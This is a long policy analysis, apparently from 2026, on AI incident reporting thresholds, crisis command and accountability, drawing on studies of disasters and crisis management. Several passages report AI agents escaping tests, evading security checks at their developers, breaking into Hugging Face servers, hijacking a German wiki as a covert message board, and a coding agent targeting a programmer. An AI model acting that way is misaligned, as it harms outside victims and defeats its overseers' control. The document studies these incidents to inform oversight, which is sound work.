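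| A pro-Russian network plants propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders, irreversible damage |
| Researchers get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent publicly targets a programmer who rejected its work | Alert | Below the triggers for escalation |
| Indian police disrupt an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
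| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly doesn't warn police about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |

The flowchart worked best on sudden, severe events where AI's role was clear, such as the espionage case. It had more trouble with harm that builds up slowly. For example, Grok produced about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. Each image might rate 2 or 3 on the severity scale, so the case reached "escalate" only because of the rule that related incidents are counted together.

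The decision to escalate the deepfakes and ChatGPT cases seems to rest on the assessors' judgement that the combined harm was severe, and another team might have judged differently. Gomez and colleagues report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm when they applied the scale's written descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining those scores.

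The flowchart doesn't count the school shooting case as an AI incident, because the AI system was a possible source of warning and not a cause. But the case is a failure to escalate, and an office that received only AI incidents would never learn from it.

Gomez and colleagues blame four features of current rules for missed incidents. The first is that some incidents become reportable only after someone is harmed. Under SB 53's clause on stolen weights, for example, the theft of a dangerous model's weights is not reportable until someone dies or is injured. The developer might know about the theft immediately but never hear about the injury, and the hospital treating the victim might know nothing about the model, so neither would have both facts the clause requires.

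SB 53 and the EU AI Act assess incidents one at a time, with no working rule for considering several small ones together. American officials had a similar problem in 2009, when a US embassy's report on a man who later tried to bomb an airliner was too weak by itself to put him on a watchlist.

Some thresholds are also too vague or too crude to use. Engineers can't easily search their logs for an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Gomez and colleagues criticise SB 53 for crude figures such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The criticism is slightly unfair, because these figures define catastrophic risk and don't apply to every category of reportable incident. A developer would also have to report losing control of a model if the model injured one person.

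The last problem is ongoing harm with no clear start or end. OpenAI has disclosed that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. There is no single event to report, so officials would escalate this harm permanently if it counted as an incident and never if it didn't. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. A developer might have to report if the 0.07% rose sharply. This would first require standard categories of harm and better data, and for now each developer would be setting its own baseline.

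The study is good evidence that thresholds can miss important incidents, but it can't show how many trivial ones the flowchart would let through, because all ten cases were already serious enough to attract attention. A second test on a few hundred ordinary complaints would have been useful.

### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, considers the veto a mistake.

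The agents did a lot of damage for an event below the reporting threshold. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. But nobody was killed or injured. The closest fit is probably SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developer, since METR and Redwood found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but it might not apply because this test was about hacking. The state would still have to conclude that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which would be hard to conclude from a break-in at a company that hosts models.

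*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition from January, and that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposed definition, which covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" might bring in failed attempts, but the definition would leave out most failures that involve no hacking, including Anthropic's false police tip.

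In the EU, the answer depends partly on whether the break-in was serious enough. The AI Act's definition requires death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think this arguably excludes the break-in, although the European Commission's non-binding guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Taking over production servers is also arguably serious harm to property, and Herbosch concludes that the incident was reportable.

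The other question is whether the Act covers a model that no company has put on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised it in October, after the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their models' break-ins. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes from a test as having entered service. A Commission official replied, in effect, that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports both views and the Commission's comparison to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

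Scannell seems to have the better reading of the Act's text, which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which may help the Commission a little, but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials, not escapes. The Commission has the better argument about purpose, since it makes no difference to the people whose servers an agent attacks whether the agent was for sale.

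Even if the Commission wins, the threshold will produce odd results. It would cover an agent that escaped and hacked a company with European customers, but might not cover one that escaped and attacked a purely Brazilian company. It would not cover an escape that staff stopped in time.

The argument was unresolved in late November, and the Commission was still questioning the two companies, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the requests went out because the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

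### RubyGems and the German wiki

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, though it may not have had to. In September, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had not filed a formal report about its agents' use in May of RubyGems, an online registry of software packages (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the episode and was in contact with OpenAI.

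Independent security researchers had revealed it a week earlier, saying the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had carried out harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim.

Whether the RubyGems incident met the reporting threshold depends on a disputed fact, and the company responsible for reporting it also decides what happened. Lowering the legal threshold wouldn't have changed much if OpenAI sincerely believed its agents had done nothing wrong, because someone outside the company would still have had to examine the logs.

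It is less clear whether OpenAI reported another episode in May to the Commission, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it as a message board. In early September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* treated this as a report about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier may have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face.

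If OpenAI did report the wiki, it went well beyond the legal minimum. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) checks the case against the Act's definition of a serious incident and finds no death, no damaged infrastructure and no obvious serious harm to property. Hennis suggests that a company can safely report such a case because the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission says the same about its reporting template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

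The table compares what would happen to these cases under different rules. Except for California's decision on Hugging Face, the entries are interpretations of the rules' wording, not official rulings.

| Event (2026) | SB 53 now | EU AI Act now | OpenAI's proposed wording | A rule that includes near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| RubyGems, by the researchers' account | Probably not | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
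| RubyGems, by OpenAI's account | No | No | No | Probably not |
| German wiki | Probably not | Doubtful | Probably not | Probably |
| False police tip | No | Probably not | No | Probably |

A company may also wait because it isn't yet sure what happened. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI discovered an agent had entered the Medicare statistics portal but took a month to tell Australia, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. The health regulations deal with this uncertainty by letting governments consult the WHO early, and an AI law could similarly call for a short first notice that the company may later withdraw.

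### The case for reporting near misses

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that reporting rules should include near misses. It points out that the public learned of none of the recent incidents through the reporting laws that several jurisdictions already had.

GovAI also recommends covering models in training, evaluation and internal use, requiring independent investigations of the more serious cases, tracing agents to their developers more reliably, and specifying which data developers must keep. It wants pilot schemes to protect companies that report early, and a requirement that developers plan their fixes and share the lessons.

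It would probably matter at least as much for a law to cover internal use as to cover near misses. Most of the known 2026 failures happened in tests, so a law that covered near misses only in products on sale would have left out nearly all of them.

Near misses happen more often than disasters, so they give officials more chances to step in. If a law had required OpenAI to report its agents' unauthorised internet access in May, an outside official could have asked in June why the agents still had a way to reach the internet. This assumes somebody would have read the report and asked, but OpenAI's own staff had the same information and let the tests continue.

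Developers that signed the EU code are expected to track near misses internally but don't have to report them to the AI Office. Hennis found that the code mentions near misses three times, for example as a reason to reassess a company's safety framework, although the AI Act never mentions them. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires near-miss reporting, whereas international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame.

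The main objection is the volume of reports. Sidhu and colleagues warn that frequent alerts already burden the AI company staff who have to check them, and that the burden will grow as the systems do. A regulator would have fewer staff and less context. Anthropic's search for break-ins flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer examination. If a careless rule treated each one as a possible near miss, one person would need about 85 working years to check them all at a minute each.

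Heavy penalties can make over-reporting worse. If a company risks a fine for missing a report but pays nothing for sending a useless one, its lawyers will tell it to send everything. American banks and other financial companies face such rules for suspicious transactions and file millions of reports a year.

No one really knows where the balance lies for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that published proposals made conflicting design choices and that no one had comprehensively analysed which choices suit which circumstances. The volume of reports looks more manageable than it did a few years ago because AI can do much of the first reading. The harder problem may be defining a near miss narrowly enough. The October guidance is a reasonable start, but its phrase "foreseeable or imminent risk" could cover almost any mistake by an agent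 with internet access.

### Different thresholds for different readers

The trade-off of a low reporting threshold looks much less severe if leaders don't have to read every report. In a tiered design, severe events go straight to people who can act, while weak signals go to analysts, who look for patterns and pass on the worrying ones.

Suppose companies notice 2,000 unusual events a year. Ten are plainly severe, 30 look minor but come from a serious problem, and 1,960 really are minor. With a high threshold, leaders see ten reports and miss the 30. With a low threshold and no analysts, they get all 2,000. If analysts read the 1,990 that aren't plainly severe, catch 80% of the disguised problems and mistakenly pass on 2% of the minor events, leaders see about 73 reports, including 34 of the 40 that matter.

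The analysts' accuracy is an assumption, and the design fails if there are too few of them or if nobody expects them to reach conclusions. Reports in a low tier can easily be filed and then ignored. The tier therefore needs its own rule for passing reports up, and harm is a poor basis for that rule because every event in the tier did little harm.

An office could instead count reports, and escalate whenever it receives three or more about the same agent in a month. If an agent produces one harmless report a month on average, chance alone will trigger this rule in about 8% of months, or roughly once a year. But a popular agent that averages ten harmless reports a month would trigger it nearly every month, so the office would need to set that agent's threshold at 15 to get the same false-alarm rate. Setting thresholds this way applies the banks' tolerance idea to reports instead of losses,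 and the office can't do it until it has enough reports to know what is normal.

Counting also works only if the reports identify the agent, which is another reason to follow GovAI's recommendation on tracing agents to their developers.

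## Once a crisis is recognised, should one agency be in command?

One agency should probably make the final decision on a few questions, such as whether a developer may restart a system it has shut down. The case for putting that agency in charge of the whole response is weaker, because people close to an emergency often have to act before any commander knows what is happening. Command also works badly among people who have never worked together. In an AI failure, an agency's control would be limited further because often only the company running the model can switch it off.

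### The belief in central command

Crises combine a severe threat, great uncertainty and very little time. Bureaucracies rely on routine and consultation, which are slow, so many researchers and officials expect authority to move upwards in an emergency. The psychologists Driskell and Salas call this idea one of the most frequently cited propositions about organisations.

't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin (1993), in *Crisis Decision Making*, point out that "centralisation" can mean that a few executives take over from their departments, that a national government takes over from local ones, or that a government uses emergency powers while parliament keeps quiet. A country can do any of these without the others. An AI office could take over from state regulators, for example, and still leave most decisions to its own junior engineers.

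Each change also has drawbacks. A small group can receive more information than it can absorb, and its members may ignore awkward facts to stay in agreement. The most senior person may not be the one who understands the problem best.

Much of the early research on crises studied presidents and their advisers during confrontations between states, where central control is easiest to find. When 't Hart and colleagues also looked at riots, accidents and disasters, they found seven patterns other than central control.

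| Pattern | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informal decentralisation | People lower down decide, whatever the rules say | Dutch police commanders in the early 1980s called in reinforcements directly and got permission afterwards |
| Formal decentralisation | Leaders hand out authority in advance | US presidents authorised some commanders to launch a nuclear counterattack after a crippling strike on Washington |
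| Bureaucratic politics | Agencies bargain or compete | National rescue teams clashed over procedures after the San Salvador earthquake |
| Non-decision | Leaders don't decide, or choose to leave the decision to others | A Belgian minister let officials at Heysel stadium decide whether a football final should go ahead |
| Paralysis | Events overwhelm the people in charge | The mayor of Amsterdam ignored notes about a mob turning on a newspaper in 1966 |
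| Situational dominance | People on the spot act because they can't wait | East German border guards opened the Berlin Wall in 1989 |
| Strategic evasion | An agency insists that the crisis belongs to someone else | Margaret Thatcher's government treated the miners' strike of 1984–85 as a law-and-order problem |

The Heysel disaster of 1985 is the strongest of these cases against strict command. British football fans attacked Italian fans before the match, and 39 people died in the panic. As the violence built up over 25 minutes, several police officers in that part of the stadium saw the danger growing. They had no specific orders and could not reach their commander, and the chain of command didn't allow them to contact anyone more senior.

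Decentralising doesn't always work either. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Bhopal chemical plant also improvised, but this did not help contain either accident. Local police who lose contact with their commanders sometimes show restraint and sometimes attack the crowd.

't Hart and colleagues suggest that how people respond to a crisis depends on how much time they think they have, how senior they are, and how rigid their organisation was beforehand. In a rigid organisation under heavy time pressure, they expect leaders to try to centralise further and field staff to freeze. In a flexible one, they expect leaders to delegate or avoid responsibility and field staff to take over. Agencies may set aside their rivalries while they have only minutes or hours to act, but 't Hart and colleagues expect the rivalries to return when the urgency fades.

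These are hypotheses, and the examples behind them are exceptions to central command, so they can't show how common such exceptions are. The work of 't Hart and colleagues gives good reason to doubt that command always moves upwards, but it offers little guidance on whether it should, because they don't measure which pattern leads to better results.

Ministers also face political pressure to centralise. The Belgian minister left the decision about the match to officials at the stadium, who he thought could judge better, and promised to take responsibility for whatever they decided. Critics in parliament and the press still attacked him for indifference. A minister who leaves an AI failure to a developer's engineers would probably face similar criticism, even if the engineers were the right people to handle it.

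### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies need central control and local discretion at the same time. His argument depends on two properties of a system:

- A system is tightly coupled if one failure quickly sets off the next and there is little slack. Responders have to act fast and in the right order, which calls for central control and drilled procedures.
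- A system is complex if its parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. The people nearest to it need freedom to investigate and try things.

A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so central control suits it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its departments can mostly run themselves. Perrow thought that nuclear plants were both complex and tightly coupled, and that no organisation could therefore run them well. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators had little time to work out a problem that no procedure had prepared them for.

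A crisis caused by AI agents in a test can be both unforeseen and fast-moving. OpenAI had not planned for its agents' message board, and in July the agents took only days to get from the open internet into Hugging Face. Responders following a rigid plan might have overlooked the importance of the message board, while an open-ended investigation might have taken too long.

Perrow's critics think organisations can switch between centralised and decentralised control. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini studied organisations that run dangerous operations with few accidents, including US aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organisations follow the formal hierarchy in quiet periods. When the pace rises, people defer to whoever has the relevant expertise. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can halt flight operations.

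But a carrier crew launches and lands aircraft every day, so its members know when to change modes and whom to trust. Regulators and AI developers have had little chance to practise together, which makes the dilemma harder for them. They can still adopt the carrier's rule that anyone may stop the operation.

The Apollo 13 team changed how it worked during a crisis. After an explosion aboard the spacecraft in 1970, NASA's flight managers still hoped to land on the Moon, while the astronauts, who had felt the jolt, were more worried about the damage. In Perrow's account, which 't Hart and colleagues summarise, control gradually moved from the ground to the crew. This account probably understates the work of engineers on the ground, who devised many of the procedures the astronauts used. NASA needed both groups and could not have relied on its original flight plan.

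### How the Incident Command System works

American firefighters developed a compromise, the Incident Command System, which creates a temporary hierarchy out of people from agencies that have no permanent authority over one another. According to the IBM Center for the Business of Government's *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises*, it began in the 1970s as a way to fight forest fires. The Department of Homeland Security later adopted it as the National Incident Management System and required every level of government to use it in emergencies.

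Suppose a lorry leaks chlorine on a bridge between two counties.

1. The first fire officer to arrive takes command, chooses a command post and tells everyone by radio.
2. As the job grows, the commander appoints people to run operations, planning, logistics and finance. Operations staff do the work at the scene, while planning staff track events and prepare the next steps. The commander keeps any job that nobody else has taken on.
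3. Crews from other agencies join one of these sections. Each person reports to a single supervisor, who ideally looks after about five people.
4. If a better-qualified officer arrives, the first officer gives a briefing and hands over command, and everyone learns of the change.
5. Both counties and the state environment agency have legal authority here, so each sends an official to a "unified command". They agree on one set of objectives, and one operations chief carries them out.
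6. Planning staff write a new plan for each shift.
7. As the work shrinks, the commander sends crews home, and they return to their normal chains of command.

The agencies remain legally separate, each with its own staff, budget and legal duties. The commander's power over them comes from laws and agreements that they accepted before the emergency, so Donald Moynihan, a public policy professor who has studied the system, treats it as a centralised kind of network.

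If every supervisor has five subordinates, an organisation of 156 people needs only three levels below the commander. Nobody needs to coordinate with more than six others, even though there are 12,090 possible pairs among 156 people.

Warnings can get lost on the way up this structure, as in any chain of command, so responders need a way to skip levels when they see something alarming. The officers at Heysel had no way to do this.

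### When command worked and when it didn't

In *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* (2007), Moynihan looked for the conditions under which the incident command system works. That report and his 2009 article, *The Network Governance of Crisis Response*, draw on emergencies including the 1993 California wildfires, the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the 2001 attack on the Pentagon, a 2002–03 outbreak of poultry disease and Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

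The command system worked best when the emergency covered a limited area and involved few responders, who already knew the system and one another. Californian fire agencies use it regularly. At the Pentagon, the county fire department took command of a response that included federal, state and local agencies. The 9/11 Commission credited the success of that response to the command system, a regional approach and trust among responders who had worked together before. It also noted that the site was easier to secure than the World Trade Center.

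The poultry outbreak was harder because it spread through backyard flocks over a wide area and many responders were new to the system. But it lasted for months, so state and federal officials, who shared command, had time to learn. Responders to a hurricane or a fast-moving AI agent do not have that time.

Moynihan's main conclusion is that temporary command does not remove the problems of a network. Responders still contest authority and have to rely on trust where formal orders don't work, and large numbers of organisations are still hard to coordinate. This seems a fair reading of the cases, but it is hard to separate the effect of the command system from the difficulty of each emergency, because the system did well mostly in easier ones, where almost any competent arrangement would have had a better chance.

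### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck the US Gulf coast on 29 August 2005, killing more than 1,300 people and flooding most of New Orleans. Federal rules already required the Incident Command System. A national response plan less than a year old explained how the federal government would help, so on paper command should have been clearer than in any earlier disaster.

In practice, several command structures operated side by side. The homeland security secretary did not formally declare an "incident of national significance" until the day after the storm. Louisiana's governor declined to hand control of the state's National Guard to the president, so the Guard and the active-duty military had separate chains of command. Many local officials had little training in the system, and the storm had destroyed much of the communications network that a commander would need.

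Federal leaders also lacked reliable information about the disaster. The Senate's inquiry, *A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006), found that on the evening of the storm the Department of Homeland Security's operations centre reported that New Orleans's levees had not been breached, although it had received reports of breaches during the day. A single commander relying on that centre would have made decisions in the false belief that the levees had held.

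The US Coast Guard was widely considered a success. Its crews rescued or evacuated more than 33,000 people, largely because local commanders could send out helicopters and boats without waiting for approval. The Coast Guard still had a hierarchy, but it had delegated authority in advance to people trained to use it, which is close to what 't Hart and colleagues call formal decentralisation.

Moynihan concludes that responders did not use incident command successfully in Katrina, yet the official reviews mostly recommended doing it better, and none questioned the basic approach. They may have been right, since a response by people who barely know the system is a poor test of it. But if reviewers always blame poor training, no disaster can count as evidence against the system. It would be better to state beforehand how many agencies, and of what kind, the system can handle, then test it near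 that limit.

### Do networks with a strong centre do better?

The responders to Hurricane Katrina had to build a command structure in days. Other researchers have compared networks that already had one central body with networks that didn't. Their evidence slightly favours having a strong central body, but most of it concerns ordinary services or institutional design.

Keith Provan and Brinton Milward's *A Preliminary Theory of Interorganizational Network Effectiveness* (1995) compared the agencies that served people with severe mental illness in Akron, Albuquerque, Providence and Tucson. It measured success by how well clients were doing, as assessed by the clients, their families and their case managers. Providence, where one core agency coordinated most of the others, did best. Tucson's agencies had many direct ties to one another but worse results. Provan and Milward concluded that a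 network works better when a central agency organises it than when all its members are loosely connected to one another.

The four-city study also found that money, stability and direct control by the state funder mattered, but four cities are too few to separate the effects of at least four explanations cleanly. Joerg Raab's *Heading towards a Network Theory of Effectiveness* describes it as one of the few studies of how effective such networks are, and repeats it with additional data. In 2015, Raab and two colleagues published a study of 39 Dutch crime-prevention networks. The effective ones tended to be stable, at least three years old and centrally organised. This supports the original finding about central organisation, but it also suggests that a new hub for AI incidents might take years to work well.

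The European Union has a different problem, because crises cross borders but most authority stays with member states. *Building European Union capacity to manage transboundary crises* (Boin, Busuioc and Groenleer, 2014) compares a network of national and European bodies with a more centralised lead agency on three criteria: sense-making (working out what is happening), coordination, and legitimacy (whether people accept that the responders have the right to act).

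An AI failure could bring these criteria into conflict. Suppose a model used by hospitals in ten countries begins to recommend dangerous doses. National regulators would understand their own hospitals, but none would see the whole pattern, so a lead agency might help with sense-making. It could also decide whether to withdraw the model everywhere at once. But patients and ministers in a country with no known cases might reject a distant agency's order to turn off a system they rely on.

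Boin and colleagues concluded that the EU's network was a logical result of building its crisis arrangements piece by piece after successive crises. They thought its shortcomings might require some elements of a lead agency, and expected a hybrid of the two models. They argued about the models' likely advantages but did not test which responds better.

The EU has been slow to give its agencies the power to command. Arjen Boin writes that governments are reluctant to give decision-making authority to international bodies, and that it was therefore unsurprising that Frontex, the EU's border agency, accomplished so little in the 2015 migration crisis. Triviño Salazar and Jordana's *Coordination Capacities of EU Agencies in Transboundary Crises* is more positive. It finds that in the banking crisis, the 2011 E. coli outbreak, the Ebola epidemic and the refugee crisis, EU agencies generally acted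 as "coordinating cushions" that absorbed tension between the authorities they answered to. This work is useful, but it doesn't give an agency the power to order anyone to close a border or switch off an AI model.

National arrangements for cyber crises are a closer comparison for AI. Boeke's *National cyber crisis management* compares four countries using Provan and Kenis's three forms of network. In the Netherlands, members governed the network jointly, based on trust and equality. Denmark had a lead agency. Estonia and the Czech Republic had something like a coordinating body, although their national cyber security centres could also enforce rules.

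Boeke identifies two choices that shape how information moves: whether a country puts its cyber response team inside or outside the intelligence services, and whether it concentrates expertise in one unit or spreads it across sectors. A team inside the intelligence services may learn more about foreign hackers, but companies may hesitate to tell it about their own mistakes. The United States has partly made the first choice for AI by appointing its director of national intelligence to chair the Super Intelligence Force.

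*Cyber governance and crisis management*, a research summary from Leiden Security and Global Affairs, reports that Boeke sees valid arguments for both centralised and distributed systems. The advantage of a centralised system is that everyone knows whom to call. The AI cases of 2026 suggest this is valuable. In one, an OpenAI email about the Medicare portal went to a general public inbox.

| Study | What it compared | How it judged success | What it found |
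|---|---|---|---|
| 't Hart and colleagues | Responses to many crises | No common measure | Authority often moves outwards or stays informal |
| Provan and Milward | Mental health networks in four cities | Clients' wellbeing, as clients, families and case managers assessed it | Central coordination, money and stability went with better results |
| Moynihan | Several US emergencies | Mainly official reviews and case histories | Command worked with prior trust, experience and a limited emergency |
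| Boin and colleagues | Two models for the EU | Arguments about sense-making, coordination and legitimacy | A hybrid is likely |
| Boeke | Cyber arrangements in four countries | No ranking by results | Central systems make it clear whom to call |

The table has no column for speed because none of these studies focused on it. None shows, for example, that a lead agency gets dangerous equipment switched off an hour sooner than a network does.

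### What has to exist beforehand

Command passes quickly only if people have already agreed who will take it and when. Cabane and Lodge, in *Dealing with Transboundary Crises in the European Union*, call for clarity on who leads each key task, at which level of government, and how. Dividing leadership by task, as they suggest, is probably more useful than looking for one commander. For example, one office might lead on warning the public and another on securing computer networks.

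Proposals for strengthening Europe's crisis arrangements include improvising each time, building up EU institutions, improving cooperation across levels of government, and making national policies more consistent. Each has weaknesses. Improvising, for example, postpones arguments about power until the crisis starts, which is the worst time to have them.

The trigger for a change of command also needs to be separate from the threshold for reporting, because a company might report hundreds of near misses a year and they would not each need a national commander. Command might change when an AI agent is still active on systems outside its operator's control, or when several countries need to act at once. Officials can check both conditions without first calculating the damage. Hurricane Katrina shows the danger of waiting for a formal declaration from someone with incomplete information.

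The agency in command also needs the legal power to act. A regulator that can only ask questions could coordinate a response but not command it. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, although it is unclear how far this power extends because of the dispute over unreleased models. The US has no comparable federal statute for AI.

Responders also need to know one another. *Building transboundary crisis management capacities*, an article in the magazine *Risk & Regulation*, recommends training people in specific tasks, such as detection, decision making and communication, instead of investing in large exercises. For AI, an inexpensive option might be a two-hour drill in which a developer's on-call engineer has to reach the right official at night, and the official has to find someone who can authorise an order. The drill should include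 a usual decision-maker who doesn't answer, since a leader who freezes or is absent can hold up everyone below.

Cyber security officials have got further with this question. The EU's NIS2 directive requires each member state to name the authorities that manage large-scale cyber crises, and to say which of them coordinates if there are several. *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (2025) discusses how the EU's new rules fit together, including a 2025 Commission proposal for crises that cross borders. Officials could use these channels for an AI failure that involves hacking, but they would need others for a model that gives dangerous medical advice.

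The Incident Command System may also need some adaptation, because firefighters can usually see the fire, while responders to an AI failure will often have to find out what is going on. The IBM Center's report is a case study of how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the system for epidemics and other "knowledge-based" crises, where much of the work is of this kind. In an AI failure, the planning section, which gathers and interprets information, might need more people than the operations section, and it might need engineers from the developer from the first hour.

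### What AI changes

AI agents can do a lot of damage before any government could assemble a command. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of the company's stored secrets in the hours before staff began shutting them down. If an agent broke into a new organisation every two hours, a developer that stopped it after six hours would limit the victims to three. If the developer waited another 24 hours for an agency's approval, there would be 15.

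The developer should not need permission to pause an agent, and its most junior on-call engineer should be able to do so, much as a sailor can halt flight operations on an aircraft carrier. Mistakenly pausing a test wastes some time and computing power, but mistakenly continuing may harm outsiders who never agreed to the risk.

Central command is better suited to decisions about restarting, which are rarely urgent. If OpenAI had needed an outside authority's approval to restart its cybersecurity tests in July, that authority might have asked what the agents had been doing on the software service they had just crashed. But it might have approved the restart anyway, because the company's own staff had not yet understood the importance of the message board.

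A company can disconnect a model during a test without affecting anyone, but once thousands of businesses rely on the model, turning it off could delay payments or medical appointments. Developers need more limited options, such as suspending one customer's agents, cutting internet access or disabling a risky tool. A commander would need to know which of these options exist before ordering a complete shutdown.

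The people best placed to act also differ by task:

| Task | Who can act first | Who should have the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agents | Developer, or the business using them | Whoever is running them, without asking permission |
| Shut the agents out of a victim's systems | Victim | Victim |
| Warn other possible victims | Developer and cyber agency | Cyber agency |
| Preserve records | Developer, user and victim | A named investigating authority |
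| Restart after a serious incident | Developer | A regulator with power to refuse |

This arrangement is a network for the first few hours and closer to a hierarchy afterwards. It reverses the usual picture, in which leaders take control at the height of the danger and loosen it later. It would leave much of the early judgement to the company whose product failed, so an agency would need records to check what the company did and a way to confirm that the AI agents had stopped.

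The arrangement fails if the developer cannot shut the model down, as when its weights are public or stolen. If such a model spread through infected computers, control of the response would be split among cloud companies, internet providers and thousands of computer owners. This would be more like the poultry outbreak than a warehouse fire, because responders to the outbreak had to find and deal with many separate flocks. A central office could publish the signs of infection and decide where to send help first, but most of the work would be local.

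A developer could also receive conflicting orders. The FBI might want an agent to keep running under close watch so that investigators can see where it goes, while the EU's AI Office might want it turned off immediately. In a forest fire, officials from the agencies involved would join a unified command and agree on one plan. The AI laws now in force don't seem to specify which order a developer should follow.

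## Can a network share information freely and still be held to account?

A network can share most of what it knows and still be held to account if the body that collects reports has no power to punish and a different body can investigate independently. US aviation has worked like this for fifty years. The arrangement suits near misses and honest mistakes, but it works much less well for serious harm, when victims want to know who was responsible.

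When a developer tells an agency that its AI agent escaped from a test, the report is both a warning to others and evidence against the developer. The easier the report is to use as evidence, the more reason the developer has to send it late, keep it vague or never write it.

### Who has to answer, and to whom

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information isn't enough, because nobody in particular has to examine it. A network that put all its incident reports online might still not be accountable to anyone.

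The consequences only have to be possible, and they needn't come from the forum itself. In many countries an ombudsman can't punish anyone but is still good at getting wrongs put right. A forum can therefore hold a network's members to account without commanding them.

The actor is harder to identify in a network. Many officials usually contribute to a government decision, so it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands. The usual answers are to blame the person at the top or to blame the whole group. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and acted willingly. Bovens notes that courts often avoid the question by treating the organisation as a single actor.

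That shortcut fails when the people involved belong to different organisations. Suppose the agent that split the pharmacy chain's order does the same to a hospital on 25 April. The chain had reported its own case within a day of understanding it. The pharmacy board had taken two weeks to pass the report on, but no rule required it to act faster. The national office had received the report four days before the hospital's case and was still deciding what to do, and nobody had told the agent's maker. Each of the four can defend its own part, and there is no larger organisation for a court to treat as one actor. After the 2009 airliner plot, the US counterterrorism centre defended itself to the Senate in much the same way.

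*“Governance”, democratic control and accountability* gives four reasons why networks weaken democratic control. Outsiders can't easily see them, they have loose ties to elected institutions, their membership is a problem in itself, and they often span several levels of government. The political scientist Yannis Papadopoulos argued in 2007 that members of such networks also tend to answer to one another more than to the public. Answering to one another has some value, since an official who breaks a promise to another agency will need that agency's help again, but this dependence also gives officials a reason not to embarrass each other.

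A body can also answer to too many forums. Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, argued that ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, suffered from "multiple accountabilities disorder". "Accountability" can mean transparency, liability, controllability, responsibility or responsiveness, and an organisation can switch between these meanings without satisfying anyone. An AI agency could easily have the same problem. If an AI agent leaked hospital records, a privacy regulator might want patients told at once, a cyber agency might want silence until the developer had fixed the flaw, and a member of parliament might want a public explanation that week.

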